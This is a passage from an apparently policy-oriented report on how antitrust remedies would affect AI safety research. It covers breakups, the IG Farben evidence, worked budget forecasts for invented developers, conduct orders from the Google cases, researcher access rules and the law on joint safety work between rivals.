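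The most concrete proposal so far came in the Google search case. On 20 November 2024, the Justice Department and a group of states asked the court to bar Google from owning or buying any interest in a rival search company or a rival AI product that answers queries. Under that proposal, Google would have had to give up its stake in Anthropic. Google had pledged $2 billion to Anthropic in 2023 for non-voting shares and a right to be consulted on important business matters, according to Bloomberg's *US Justice Department seeks to unwind Google’s Anthropic deal*.

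*Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (Brennan, 2025) gives the antimonopoly case for the proposal. Brennan works at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and once worked for Google. She argues that only the richest firms can afford large stakes in AI developers, and that Google's illegal search monopoly helped pay for its stake in Anthropic, which she put at $3 billion. A sale would therefore take away some of what Google gained by breaking the law. Brennan also sees such investments as a way for large firms to control competitors, though this argument is weaker here because Google has no votes in Anthropic.

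Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that a forced, hurried sale could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. Anthropic also argued that weakening it would strengthen its much larger rivals and so cause the harm the enforcers wanted to remedy, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

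The enforcers dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. They explained in the US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered for the remedies trial pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". They still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so they asked for advance notice of new investments instead. They didn't estimate the risk or mention safety research.

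Brennan saw the retreat as a sign that the department was moving closer to the Trump administration's deregulatory approach to AI. Two days earlier, Britain's competition authority had closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The timing is consistent with her explanation, but it doesn't show that the department's stated reason was false.

Anthropic opposed the notice requirement too. In April the judge refused Anthropic's request to give input on the issue, Perlman (2025) reported in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*. In May the company argued in court papers that the requirement would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, according to Godoy of Reuters.

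Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting one of its main investors, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. In a forced sale, the buyer would pay Google, and Anthropic would lose no cash. The harm would come when Anthropic next tried to raise money. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion needs to raise $10 billion. It has to issue new shares equal to 10% of its existing ones, or 12.5% if a forced sale has lowered its value to $80 billion. Its existing owners are worse off in the second case, but the developer still gets the full $10 billion. Its safety budget would shrink only if new investors declined to invest or managers cut spending to support the share price.

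Google's 13.4% stake is now worth far more, about $200 billion at Anthropic's valuation when it went public in November 2026. No buyer could easily take all the shares at once, but they now trade publicly, so a court could let Google sell them over several years. The computing contracts would matter more to Anthropic's researchers, and they would stay in force after a sale of shares unless the court cancelled them too.

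ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank whose corporate donors have included Google, criticized the 2024 proposals, warning that forced sharing of search data would turn the court into a "central planner". The argument was about data rather than AI investments, but it can be applied to breakups. It counts more strongly against separating a laboratory that would need a supervised computing contract for years than against a sale of shares, which a court would not have to supervise once it was complete.

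### One laboratory into several rivals: the IG Farben evidence

The breakup of Bell was a vertical split, which separated businesses at different stages of supplying the same service. Turning one AI laboratory into several competitors would be a horizontal split. *Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022), a study of a German chemical company, provides the best evidence on innovation after a horizontal split.

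IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world and produced 5.8% of all patents by German inventors. It also used slave labour and built a plant at Auschwitz. After the Second World War the Allies broke it up because of its importance to the German war economy. They split it largely along their occupation zones into BASF in the French zone, Bayer in the British, Hoechst in the American, and about a dozen smaller companies. The three main successors were legally separate by early 1952.

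Poege sorted German chemical patents into 135 technology classes. In some classes, several future successors had been active before the war, so the breakup created competitors. In others, IG Farben had done little work or had concentrated it in one place, so the breakup changed almost nothing.

Poege measured the difference with a standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a single firm with 100% scores 10,000. In synthetic plastics, for example, IG Farben had 51% of the pre-war patents. Treating its successors as separate firms lowers the index for that class from 2,647 to 869. Poege then compared classes with large reductions to classes with small ones, before and after the breakup.

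Between 1948–51 and 1952–61, patenting rose 77% more in a class where the breakup lowered the index by 200 points than in one where the index didn't change, or about 36 extra patents per class each year. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a range of roughly 43% to 117%. The estimate weights patents by quality, which Poege judged from how closely later patents resembled them and how little they resembled earlier ones. Without patents by IG Farben and its successors, the estimate is still about 60%, so outsiders were responsible for much of the rise.

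IG Farben might have put more research into fields that were going to grow anyway, so Poege ignored how much it had invested in each field. He looked only at how its research in each field was spread across the later occupation zones, which the company couldn't have had in mind when it chose its sites. Patenting still rose, by around 20% for a typical difference between fields (one standard deviation). The main result also held after Poege allowed for war damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany.

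At first, companies seem to have patented more of their existing inventions. The number of patents jumped in 1952 while their average quality fell. Quality recovered within a few years, and the quality-weighted count rose gradually, which is consistent with companies also doing more research.

The successors also patented more, and their output rose relative to that of Siemens and AEG, two electrical companies that the Allies left whole. A comparison of so few companies can't establish the cause, though. The successors continued to spend a high and steady share of revenue on research. They stayed in the same fields, but the wording of their patents became less alike, which suggests they were trying different approaches.

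In a separate analysis of 355 firms, Poege found that firms working on technology similar to IG Farben's increased their patenting most. Selling the same products as IG Farben mattered less. This is likely because firms learned from the inventions of IG Farben's successors.

An AI laboratory would be harder to divide than IG Farben was. IG Farben had at least 25 research laboratories, and many of its units had their own patent offices. BASF, one of its successors, received more than 2,200 patents for inventions by its own units and only 76 for inventions they had made jointly with another unit. At a frontier AI developer, many researchers work on the same family of models and share the same chips. The successors could each take a copy of the model, but they would have to divide the computing power that safety experiments need.

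A breakup would also divide the staff. Suppose a court split Alder, the invented developer from the baseline, into three equal companies. Its 120 core safety staff would become three groups of 40, and its 36 long-term researchers would become three groups of 12. If a project needed 20 specialists, no successor company could continue it without moving people from other work. However, three smaller groups might try a wider range of methods, as the IG Farben successors did.

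The Allies also gave every successor free licences to IG Farben's old patents, so Poege measured the effect of a breakup combined with licensing. Outsiders could also learn from new patents, because patents are public. The successors to an AI laboratory could keep their safety tools secret, and other developers would then learn much less from them.

Competition between AI successors could also be more dangerous, since adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster in the race model by Armstrong and co-authors. IG Farben's shareholders received shares in every successor, and Poege thinks this may have softened competition. Having the same shareholders might also slow a race between AI successors at first, but this effect would fade as the companies sold shares to new investors.

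### A worked forecast

Suppose a search company owns an AI laboratory called Rowan, which states its safety budget as $200 million a year. A court orders the company to spin Rowan off as an independent firm. To forecast the new budget, an economist can apply the earlier decision rule, m × k × B + e ≥ c, to each kind of safety work. Here m is market share, k is the part of the harm that the firm bears, B is the harm avoided, e is the gain over rivals, and c is the cost. The inputs are invented, and money is in millions of dollars a year.

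| Kind of work | c | B | k | e with the parent | e after the spin-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that customers ask for | 80 | 300 | 0.8 | 20 | 70 |
| Applied interpretability | 40 | 200 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 (low case) or 25 |
| Long-term research | 40 | 500 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra tests for business customers | 30 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |

Rowan also spends 40 on legally required tests, which must continue in every case. Some values of e rise after the spin-off because Rowan then depends on its own sales, so winning a cautious customer matters more.

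With its parent, Rowan has 30% of the market. In the low case, the search company switches to a rival's model and Rowan's share falls to 10%. In the middle case, the company gives Rowan part of its business and Rowan's share falls to 20%. In the high case, the company stays a full customer and Rowan's share remains 30%. The table shows how much each kind of work is worth to Rowan and whether Rowan would fund it.

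| Kind of work | Cost | With the parent | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that customers ask for | 80 | 92, yes | 94, yes | 118, yes | 142, yes |
| Applied interpretability | 40 | 45, yes | 25, no | 45, yes | 55, yes |
| Long-term research | 40 | 45, yes | 15, no | 30, no | 45, yes |
| Extra tests for business customers | 30 | 24, no | 18, no | 26, no | 34, yes |
| Tests required by law | 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
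| **Total safety budget** | | **200** | **120** | **160** | **230** |

The budget falls by 40% in the low case and 20% in the middle case, and rises by 15% in the high case. If the economist gives these cases probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average budget is $162 million. That average doesn't show that long-term research has only a 20% chance of surviving. These probabilities apply only if the order takes effect.

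The forecast is sensitive to the price of chips, and a higher price can reduce safety work as much as the loss of a large customer. Suppose computing makes up half the cost of safety work, and an outside supplier charges 30% more for it than the parent did. Safety work then costs 15% more. In the middle case, applied interpretability costs $46 million but is worth only $45 million to Rowan, so Rowan drops it and keeps only the work that used to cost $120 million, the same as in the low case. In the high case, Rowan drops both the long-term research and the extra tests.

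Rowan's safety budget also depends on how much money it can raise. Suppose it spends $4 billion a year and earns $2.5 billion from sales, so it needs $1.5 billion from investors. If it can raise only $1 billion, it has to cut its spending by 12.5%. Cutting safety by the same percentage would reduce the middle case from $160 million to $140 million. Because funding for the legally required tests can't be cut, the full $20 million would come from the other safety work, which would lose a sixth of its money.

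### Common errors

Few safety methods are patented, so measuring safety research by patents is a common mistake. For example, applying Poege's 77% to Rowan's budget would produce an unreliable forecast of $354 million. Patents would also be a misleading measure in Bell's case, because patenting rose across the industry while Bell's own researchers moved away from basic science.

Forecasters may also rely too much on managers' promises to protect the old budget. AT&T kept similar promises for several years after 1984, but it had lost the telephone charge that had paid for the research. The stated budget may be incomplete too. If Rowan's $200 million left out $100 million of computing that its parent supplied free, a new firm that kept spending $200 million would have cut its safety research by a third.

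Counting only the research of the company in court leads to the opposite mistake, because new firms may add their own. Ederer (2021) notes in *Discussion of “Competition and Innovation”* that additional suppliers entered the market and prices fell after the IG Farben breakup. In Rowan's case, the search company might set up a replacement laboratory that spends $50 million a year on safety. In the middle case, the two firms would then spend a total of $210 million a year, 5% more than before the breakup. But if the replacement laboratory spent its money on safeguards for its own products, neither firm would do the long-term research.

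## Conduct orders: data sharing, exclusive deals and access for researchers

The two judges who found Google to be an illegal monopolist ordered it to change how it does business but did not break it up. Neither case was about safety research, so any effect on that research has to be inferred. But the two orders show what judges will and won't impose on the owner of a frontier developer, and one of them covers AI products.

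### The search order

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying phone makers, carriers and browser developers to make it the default. He set out the remedy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 2 September.

Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It may still pay for placement, but it can't make a payment depend on the partner keeping a product in place for more than a year, taking a second Google product or turning away a rival.

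Google must also share raw data with qualified competitors, but not the models it built from that data. They get one snapshot of part of its search index and, at least twice, data on what users searched for and clicked on. Judge Mehta refused to make Google share the data that trains its Gemini models, because the enforcers hadn't shown that Google's search data made its AI products better than those of rivals. Competitors can also buy search results and search advertisements from Google, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own.

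No witness at the liability trial in the Google search case described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Judge Mehta decided that Google must not repeat in AI what it had done in search. He also widened the data sharing so that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could apply for access.

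The two sides then disagreed about almost every definition. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 5 December, settled the wording. The order covers an AI product if one of its principal functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics using public information. To qualify for the data, a competitor must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search markets. It must show this again every year, because Judge Mehta feared that a company might take the data and drop its plans.

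A five-member technical committee helps the enforcers monitor compliance with the order. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee advises on who qualifies and on privacy safeguards, but only the enforcers and the court can enforce the order. The order lasts six years, whereas Google had proposed three and the enforcers up to ten.

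### The advertising order

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the technology for selling advertisements on websites. Google had tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to DFP, publishers' software for managing their advertising space. The government wanted Google to sell AdX. In a two-page order on 2 September 2026, she rejected both that sale and a possible later sale of most of DFP, according to PPC Land's *doj loses adx divestiture bid as brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

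Instead, Google must make both products work with Prebid, an open-source system for advertising auctions, and AdX must send live bids to rival publishers' software, according to the Department of Justice (2026). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) adds that Google's main tool for advertisers may not steer bids to Google's own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee the order for six years, rather than the 15 the government requested. The order doesn't make Google open up DV360, its buying tool for large advertisers.

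### Why neither judge ordered a breakup

Under the Microsoft precedent, a judge needs stronger proof that illegal conduct created or preserved a monopoly before breaking up a company than before restricting its conduct. Judge Mehta found that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance, but so had lawful advantages such as the quality of its search engine. Google's ownership of Chrome was also legal, and more than 80% of the browser's users live outside the US market that the case covered. He expected Chrome to become a worse product if separated from Google, because it relies on Google's computers, security staff and software. The enforcers' own economist predicted that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

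Judge Brinkema called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya reports that the judge thought a breakup too complex, expected data sharing and interoperability to achieve the same thing, and criticised the government for not having a buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt the market anyway. Timing was another factor, because conduct rules "could go forward whether there is an appeal pending or not", as Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* quotes her, while a sale would probably have to wait.

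Critics think both judges left the monopolies in place. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that Google can still pay to be the default, the conduct at the centre of the search case. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control of advertising technology to continue. Montoya, the most specific critic, points out that the government had shown that Google replaced unpopular policies with new ones that had a similar effect, and that it had violated remedies ordered in other countries. If that pattern continues, six years of rules against particular practices may achieve little.

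The government's lawyer warned that conduct rules would mean endless litigation, according to PPC Land's *judge spares googles ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. The continuing dispute over Judge Mehta's order gives that warning some early support.

The outcomes of both cases could still change. The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court in Washington to hear their search appeals as early as 9 December 2026, Law360 reported, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Google is also appealing in the advertising case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. In September the Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing the court's refusal to break up Google's ad tech business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

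American enforcers have tried and failed three times to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Three cases are a small sample, and the one against Meta failed at the liability stage. Still, a conduct order against an AI developer is much more likely than a breakup.

### Likely effects on safety research

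Nobody has measured how any of these orders affects safety research. The table's second column is factual, and the other three are inferences from the incentives described earlier.

| Order | Imposed on Google? | Amount | Kind | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive deals | Yes, in search | Small change either way | More safeguards that customers notice | Little change |
| Data sharing | Yes, in search | Small fall if it covers future data | Little change | Rivals gain, researchers may not |
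| Interoperability | Yes, in advertising | Small rise | More testing of connections between systems | Wider for outside monitoring tools |
| Equal terms for cloud and chips | No | Rise at smaller developers | More large experiments | Wider among developers |
| Limits on favouring own products | Yes in advertising, refused in search | Unclear | Fewer built-in safeguards, more independent ones | Wider if customers can choose a tool |

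The search case shows that the threat of a ban on exclusive deals can change contracts before a judge rules. Weeks before the remedies trial, Google waived terms that had limited three Android partners' freedom to promote rival AI assistants. The case doesn't show that anyone then chose an assistant because it was safer. The idea that customers would do so is an inference from Shapiro's point that a firm innovates more when customers can switch to a better product. Any gain would be mainly in safety that customers can see, such as fewer leaked files.

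A ban on exclusive deals can also cost a developer money. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the baseline, has revenue of $2 billion, including $300 million from a cloud company with the exclusive right to resell its model. The cloud company would pay only $200 million for a non-exclusive right. Unless Alder found other resellers, the ban would reduce its revenue by 5%, and a proportionate cut to its $90 million safety budget would be $4.5 million.

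Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments altogether because of this kind of damage. Losing the payments would harm Google's partners, in some cases to a "crippling" degree. A judge could use the same reasoning to protect safety research, but only if someone produced evidence of the likely damage. Mehta rejected several other proposals because the enforcers had offered little or no evidence for them.

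Economists in the Google search case disagreed about how far mandatory data sharing weakens a company's incentive to innovate, a problem that also arises with safety tools. Kevin Murphy, for Google, testified that continuous sharing discourages new work more than a single disclosure does, "because innovation is about the future, not so much about the past". Tasneem Chipty, for the enforcers, replied that Google would have to keep improving as its rivals did. Judge Mehta allowed for both arguments by ordering one snapshot of the index and a capped number of releases of user data. Both economists were making predictions without results from a comparable order.

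How much rivals would benefit is also uncertain. The ruling cites a study of desktop search by Allcott and colleagues, which estimated that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8% and change Bing's market share by roughly 1%. Judge Mehta thought the gain might be larger on phones, where Bing has far less data of its own.

In an AI case, the equivalent data would probably be conversations with a model and users' ratings of its answers. Rivals would use most of this to improve their products, but some of it would help safety researchers, especially records of attempted misuse and rare failures. A university or a nonprofit testing group has no plan to compete with Google, so it couldn't qualify for data under a definition like Judge Mehta's. An order could therefore share a large collection of safety data with rival developers but not with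 independent researchers.

An interoperability order requires a firm to make its products work with other companies' products. Microsoft had to disclose technical details so that rival software could work with Windows. The courts refused to make it release its browser's source code, a step they considered effectively a breakup. A judge might well take the same view of an order to release an AI model's weights.

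For safety, the most useful version would let outside monitoring tools connect to a developer's AI agents. If four developers each used their own interface, five makers of monitors would have to build 20 connections in total. With a common interface, like the one Prebid provides in advertising, each of the nine companies would build only one. But each connection gives attackers another way in, so developers would have to spend more time on routine security testing.

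Neither judge ordered equal terms for cloud and chips. The nearest precedent is the equal-access rule in the Bell decree. A similar rule would help developers that now pay more than a cloud company's own laboratory does. In the middle case of the earlier forecast for Rowan, a 30% rise in chip prices was enough to end its applied interpretability work, and equal terms might have saved that work.

Price is only part of the problem. A cloud company could raise the price for everyone, including its own laboratory, since the laboratory's payments would go to its parent. When chips are scarce, a place in the queue may matter more than the price. A rule that covered only large contracts would not help universities. Cheaper computing would also help smaller developers catch up with the leader. In the race model, that makes all developers less willing to delay a release for testing.

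**Limits on favouring one's own products.** Judge Mehta found no legal or factual basis for a long list of bans on self-preferencing, while Judge Brinkema ordered a specific ban on steering advertisers' bids. A broad ban could discourage AI developers from including safety monitors with their models. If Alder sold its model with its own safety monitor switched on, a rival monitor maker could complain that Alder was favouring itself. Alder might then sell the model without a monitor, and some customers would never buy one. A rule that let customers replace the default monitor would avoid this and still give independent makers a market.

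### Access for outside researchers

An order for access would widen safety research more directly than the other conduct orders, because many outside researchers lack a frontier model to work on. Such an order could grant several levels of access. With broad permission to query a model, researchers can test its behavior without the developer blocking their accounts. With access to the model's internals, they can read its activations and study why it behaves as it does. With logs and training records, they can investigate what an agent did in real use and how a fault arose.

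Developers now grant the deeper kinds of access voluntarily, as OpenAI does in its pilot with four outside groups, and can withdraw it. No antitrust judge has made a developer provide such access. An American judge might well refuse, because a remedy has to fit the violation. Judge Mehta rejected a public education campaign and new rights for website publishers partly for that reason. An order for access would be easier to justify if the developer had broken the law by shutting out independent testing companies. Otherwise, access would probably have to come from legislation or from a consent decree, which needs the developer's agreement.

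The European Union requires something similar in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. To get private data, such as records of how a platform recommends posts, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the platform a request that it must answer.

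Applicants for private data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also be able to keep the data secure, and must publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern serious risks to society in the EU or ways of reducing them. A platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, and must suggest an alternative. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create significant risks to security or confidential information.

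The EU's Digital Services Act has been slow to give researchers access to data. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers couldn't apply for private data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. By the end of that year, the clearest results concerned public data. TikTok and Meta had set up research tools, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The legal right gave researchers a regulator that could act on their behalf, but it took more than two years to produce a fine, and these results don't show that the platforms became safer.

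The vetting rules could carry over to AI with few changes, but the data is different. A platform's records already exist, while a model produces activations only when someone runs it, so an AI access order would have to include computing power. Alder uses 2% of its chip hours for safety experiments. Reserving another 0.2% for outside researchers would give them a tenth of the computing power its own safety researchers have.

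Suppose the order also raised outside researchers' time at Alder from 60 to 600 person-weeks a year. That is about 13 full-time researchers, compared with the 70 Alder employees whose work needs frontier access. Most of the 13 would have been doing safety research somewhere anyway, so the total amount of research might hardly change. But they could now study a frontier model, and they would take what they learned back to other organisations.

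### Objections to forced access

Developers can object that visitors take up scarce staff time. If one Alder employee can support five visitors at once, hosting 600 person-weeks takes 120 weeks of staff time, or two to three people, about 2% of the core safety team. A small developer would have to commit a much larger share of its staff and could reasonably ask for a lower quota.

Privacy is a harder problem because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and the most useful records are often the most revealing. The search case had the same conflict, since rivals most needed the rare queries that Google sees and they don't, but a rare query can also identify the person who typed it. Google argued that the court should reject the order because it didn't specify how to anonymize the data. Judge Mehta disagreed and left the safeguards to be worked out with the technical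 committee, to which he added privacy expertise. He also put off deciding how many data releases to require until it was clear how useful the data would be after privacy protection. For safety research, it would probably be better to use the approach suggested earlier for model weights, in which researchers work on the developer's own computers and take away only results.

Outside researchers who study a model's weaknesses could leak them, or publish a way around its safeguards before the developer has fixed it. Vetting researchers and having them work in secure rooms reduces the risk of leaks. Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix the problem, but the delay needs a time limit, or the developer could use it to suppress embarrassing findings.

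The strongest commercial objection is that a rival could use a model's answers to train a cheap imitation. Google argued similarly in the search case that competitors could use its data to train a model that mimicked its rankings. Judge Mehta thought the danger overstated, in part because Google's own expert said only that rivals could improve, not that they could match Google. That reply is weaker for AI because a model's answers are the product itself, whereas click data is an input to a search engine. The European rule that researchers must be independent of commercial interests deals with most of the problem. A limit on the number of queries would deal with some of the rest, and it would seldom hinder researchers trying to understand a failure, since they rarely need millions of answers.

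### How conduct orders fail

Conduct orders often take effect too late. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and about six years later they were still arguing over how to carry out the remedy. In the advertising case, Google's lawyer estimated that changes would take 12 to 18 months, which could use up a quarter of the order's six years. The Microsoft decree of 2002 was due to last five years, but the court extended it to 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce usable technical documents for its rivals.

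An order can also fail because of how it defines the products it covers. The search order covers AI products that answer questions on a wide variety of topics. A model built mainly to write software might fall outside that definition, and Google could then sign exclusive contracts for it. The enforcers had proposed covering anything that uses generative AI, but Judge Mehta found that this would include features of Gmail and Google Photos that had nothing to do with the case. Drafters therefore risk either missing new products or having a judge reject the definition as too broad.

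A developer could comply with an access order written in general terms by offering researchers an old model on slow computers. A general clause against evasion won't necessarily prevent this. In the Google search case, the enforcers asked for a ban on conduct that would frustrate the order's purposes, and Judge Mehta refused because an injunction must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail.

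The procedures for getting access to AI products are also slow compared with how quickly the products change. Under the European rules, a regulator can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application for private data. If the platform asks for changes, that can add about four weeks. If an AI developer replaced its best model every 26 weeks, a researcher who applied on the day a model came out and faced both delays would have about six weeks to study it before it was replaced.

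## Orders that limit or allow joint safety work between rivals

A breakup makes joint safety research more valuable but also legally riskier. Under the earlier decision rule, small firms may have to pool their money for a safety project that one large firm would have funded alone. What was a budget decision inside one company then becomes an agreement between competitors, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Such agreements are suspect under competition law because rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to do less about it, as the US government accused the car industry of doing in 1969.

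### The car makers' pact on pollution controls

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The car makers began a joint research programme through their trade association in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share pollution-control patents royalty-free. The agreement seemed to serve the public, since any company that found a solution would share it with the others.

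In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and that no company would fit a new device before the others. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted a device to recycle engine fumes on all new American cars for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. The government also accused them of agreeing in 1964 to tell California's regulators that exhaust controls would be impossible before the 1967 models. California then approved exhaust devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers met that date with their own equipment.

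Sharing patents could discourage research, because a firm whose rivals get its results free loses its edge over them and may decide a project isn't worth the cost. A sharing agreement therefore needs to replace that incentive, for example with a fixed contribution to a common budget. The car makers had little incentive to begin with, because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

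The companies settled in 1969 without a trial and without admitting the allegations. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, exchanging confidential technical information about them, or cross-licensing future patents. It also barred joint statements to regulators about emission standards unless the regulator allowed them. The companies had to license the patents they had already pooled, free of charge, to anyone who asked. In the early 1980s the court loosened the decree with the support of the Justice Department, which had become more favourable to joint research. In 1992 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler set up a joint research organisation, USCAR, whose work included reducing emissions.

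The decree's effect on emissions research is hard to isolate because Congress passed much stricter limits only a year later. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants by the mid-1970s, and most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. The legal deadline probably did more than the decree. The events of 1964 are better evidence about the pact itself, since they suggest that independent suppliers and a legal requirement together ended a delay that the car makers had described as unavoidable.

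### How American law judges agreements between rivals

A court in a section 1 case first asks whether the companies made an agreement. If they did, it applies one of two tests, and the choice of test often determines the outcome. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider any justification. The court judges most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

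Agreements to limit output normally fall under the per se rule, and even the rule of reason leaves little room for arguments about safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A developer could therefore argue that joint testing gives customers more reliable products, but probably not that competition in AI is too dangerous.

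Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount.

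The act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information, so Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that a well-drafted AI safety project could qualify. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, and it generally excludes terms that stop a member from doing separate research. Both exclusions would apply to the kind of pact the government accused the car makers of making.

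Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they plan to do, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter reassures companies, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can still decide to sue later.

Rivals now have less general guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew guidelines that described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead.

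### Four activities, from safest to riskiest

The legal treatments in this table are likely outcomes, because no court has yet ruled on joint AI safety work. The last column gives one way each activity could reduce safety research.

| Activity | Likely legal treatment | Main legal danger | How it could reduce safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing findings | Legal, because there is no agreement | Public offers to slow down if rivals do | Rivals could agree on what to withhold |
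| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Revealing release dates and unreleased features | Everyone relies on the same tests and misses the same faults |
| Pooled research funds | Rule of reason, with lower damages after notification | Limits on members' own research | The pool replaces members' own spending |
| An agreed slowdown | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement itself limits output | Developers may avoid tests that could trigger a pause |

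Publishing findings is safe under antitrust law when each developer decides for itself what to publish. A paper that explains how a monitoring method works helps every rival without committing any of them to anything. Public statements about the future pace of development are riskier. If one chief executive writes that the company would slow down if its competitors did, and the others reply that they agree, a plaintiff can present the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

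In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. Felstead notes that they used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. If so, antitrust law limited the testing where it would have been most useful, since faults are easiest to correct before release. But the developers also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

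Rivals can reduce the legal risk by putting an independent tester between them. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the baseline, and two competitors each give a model to the same testing group. The group gives each developer a full account of its own model's failures, and tells the other two only the type of fault and how to look for it. No developer learns a rival's release date or its model's commercial strengths. The other two can still check their own models for the fault, though they may take longer to find it without the full details.

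Sharing reports of accidents and near misses carries a risk similar to that of joint testing. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The exemption might cover some warnings about AI, such as a report that an agent had broken into another company's computers. It probably would not cover a warning that a training method makes models deceptive, unless Congress broadened the law.

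Pooled research funds can pay for projects that no single developer would fund, but they can also disguise a cut in total spending. Suppose three developers each spend $30 million a year on safety research. They announce a $45 million joint fund, contribute $15 million each, and quietly reduce their own research to $10 million each. Total spending falls from $90 million to $75 million. The change may still be worthwhile if more than $15 million of the original work was duplicated, but the developers would also have fewer independent teams checking one another's ideas.

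A joint safety research fund is easier to defend if its members remain free to do the same research alone. Comparing each member's total safety spending before and after it joins would show whether the fund had added anything.

An agreed slowdown carries the most legal risk of any form of joint safety work. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, which Felstead describes as the most developed, developers would first test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. The developers would resume once they had dealt with the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

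The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves to pause. If each decides for itself, there is probably no illegal agreement, but a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

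For a joint pause to work, developers would need to notify one another, verify that everyone had stopped, and punish anyone that cheated. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove an agreement. Removing them would make the pause legally safer but easier to break.

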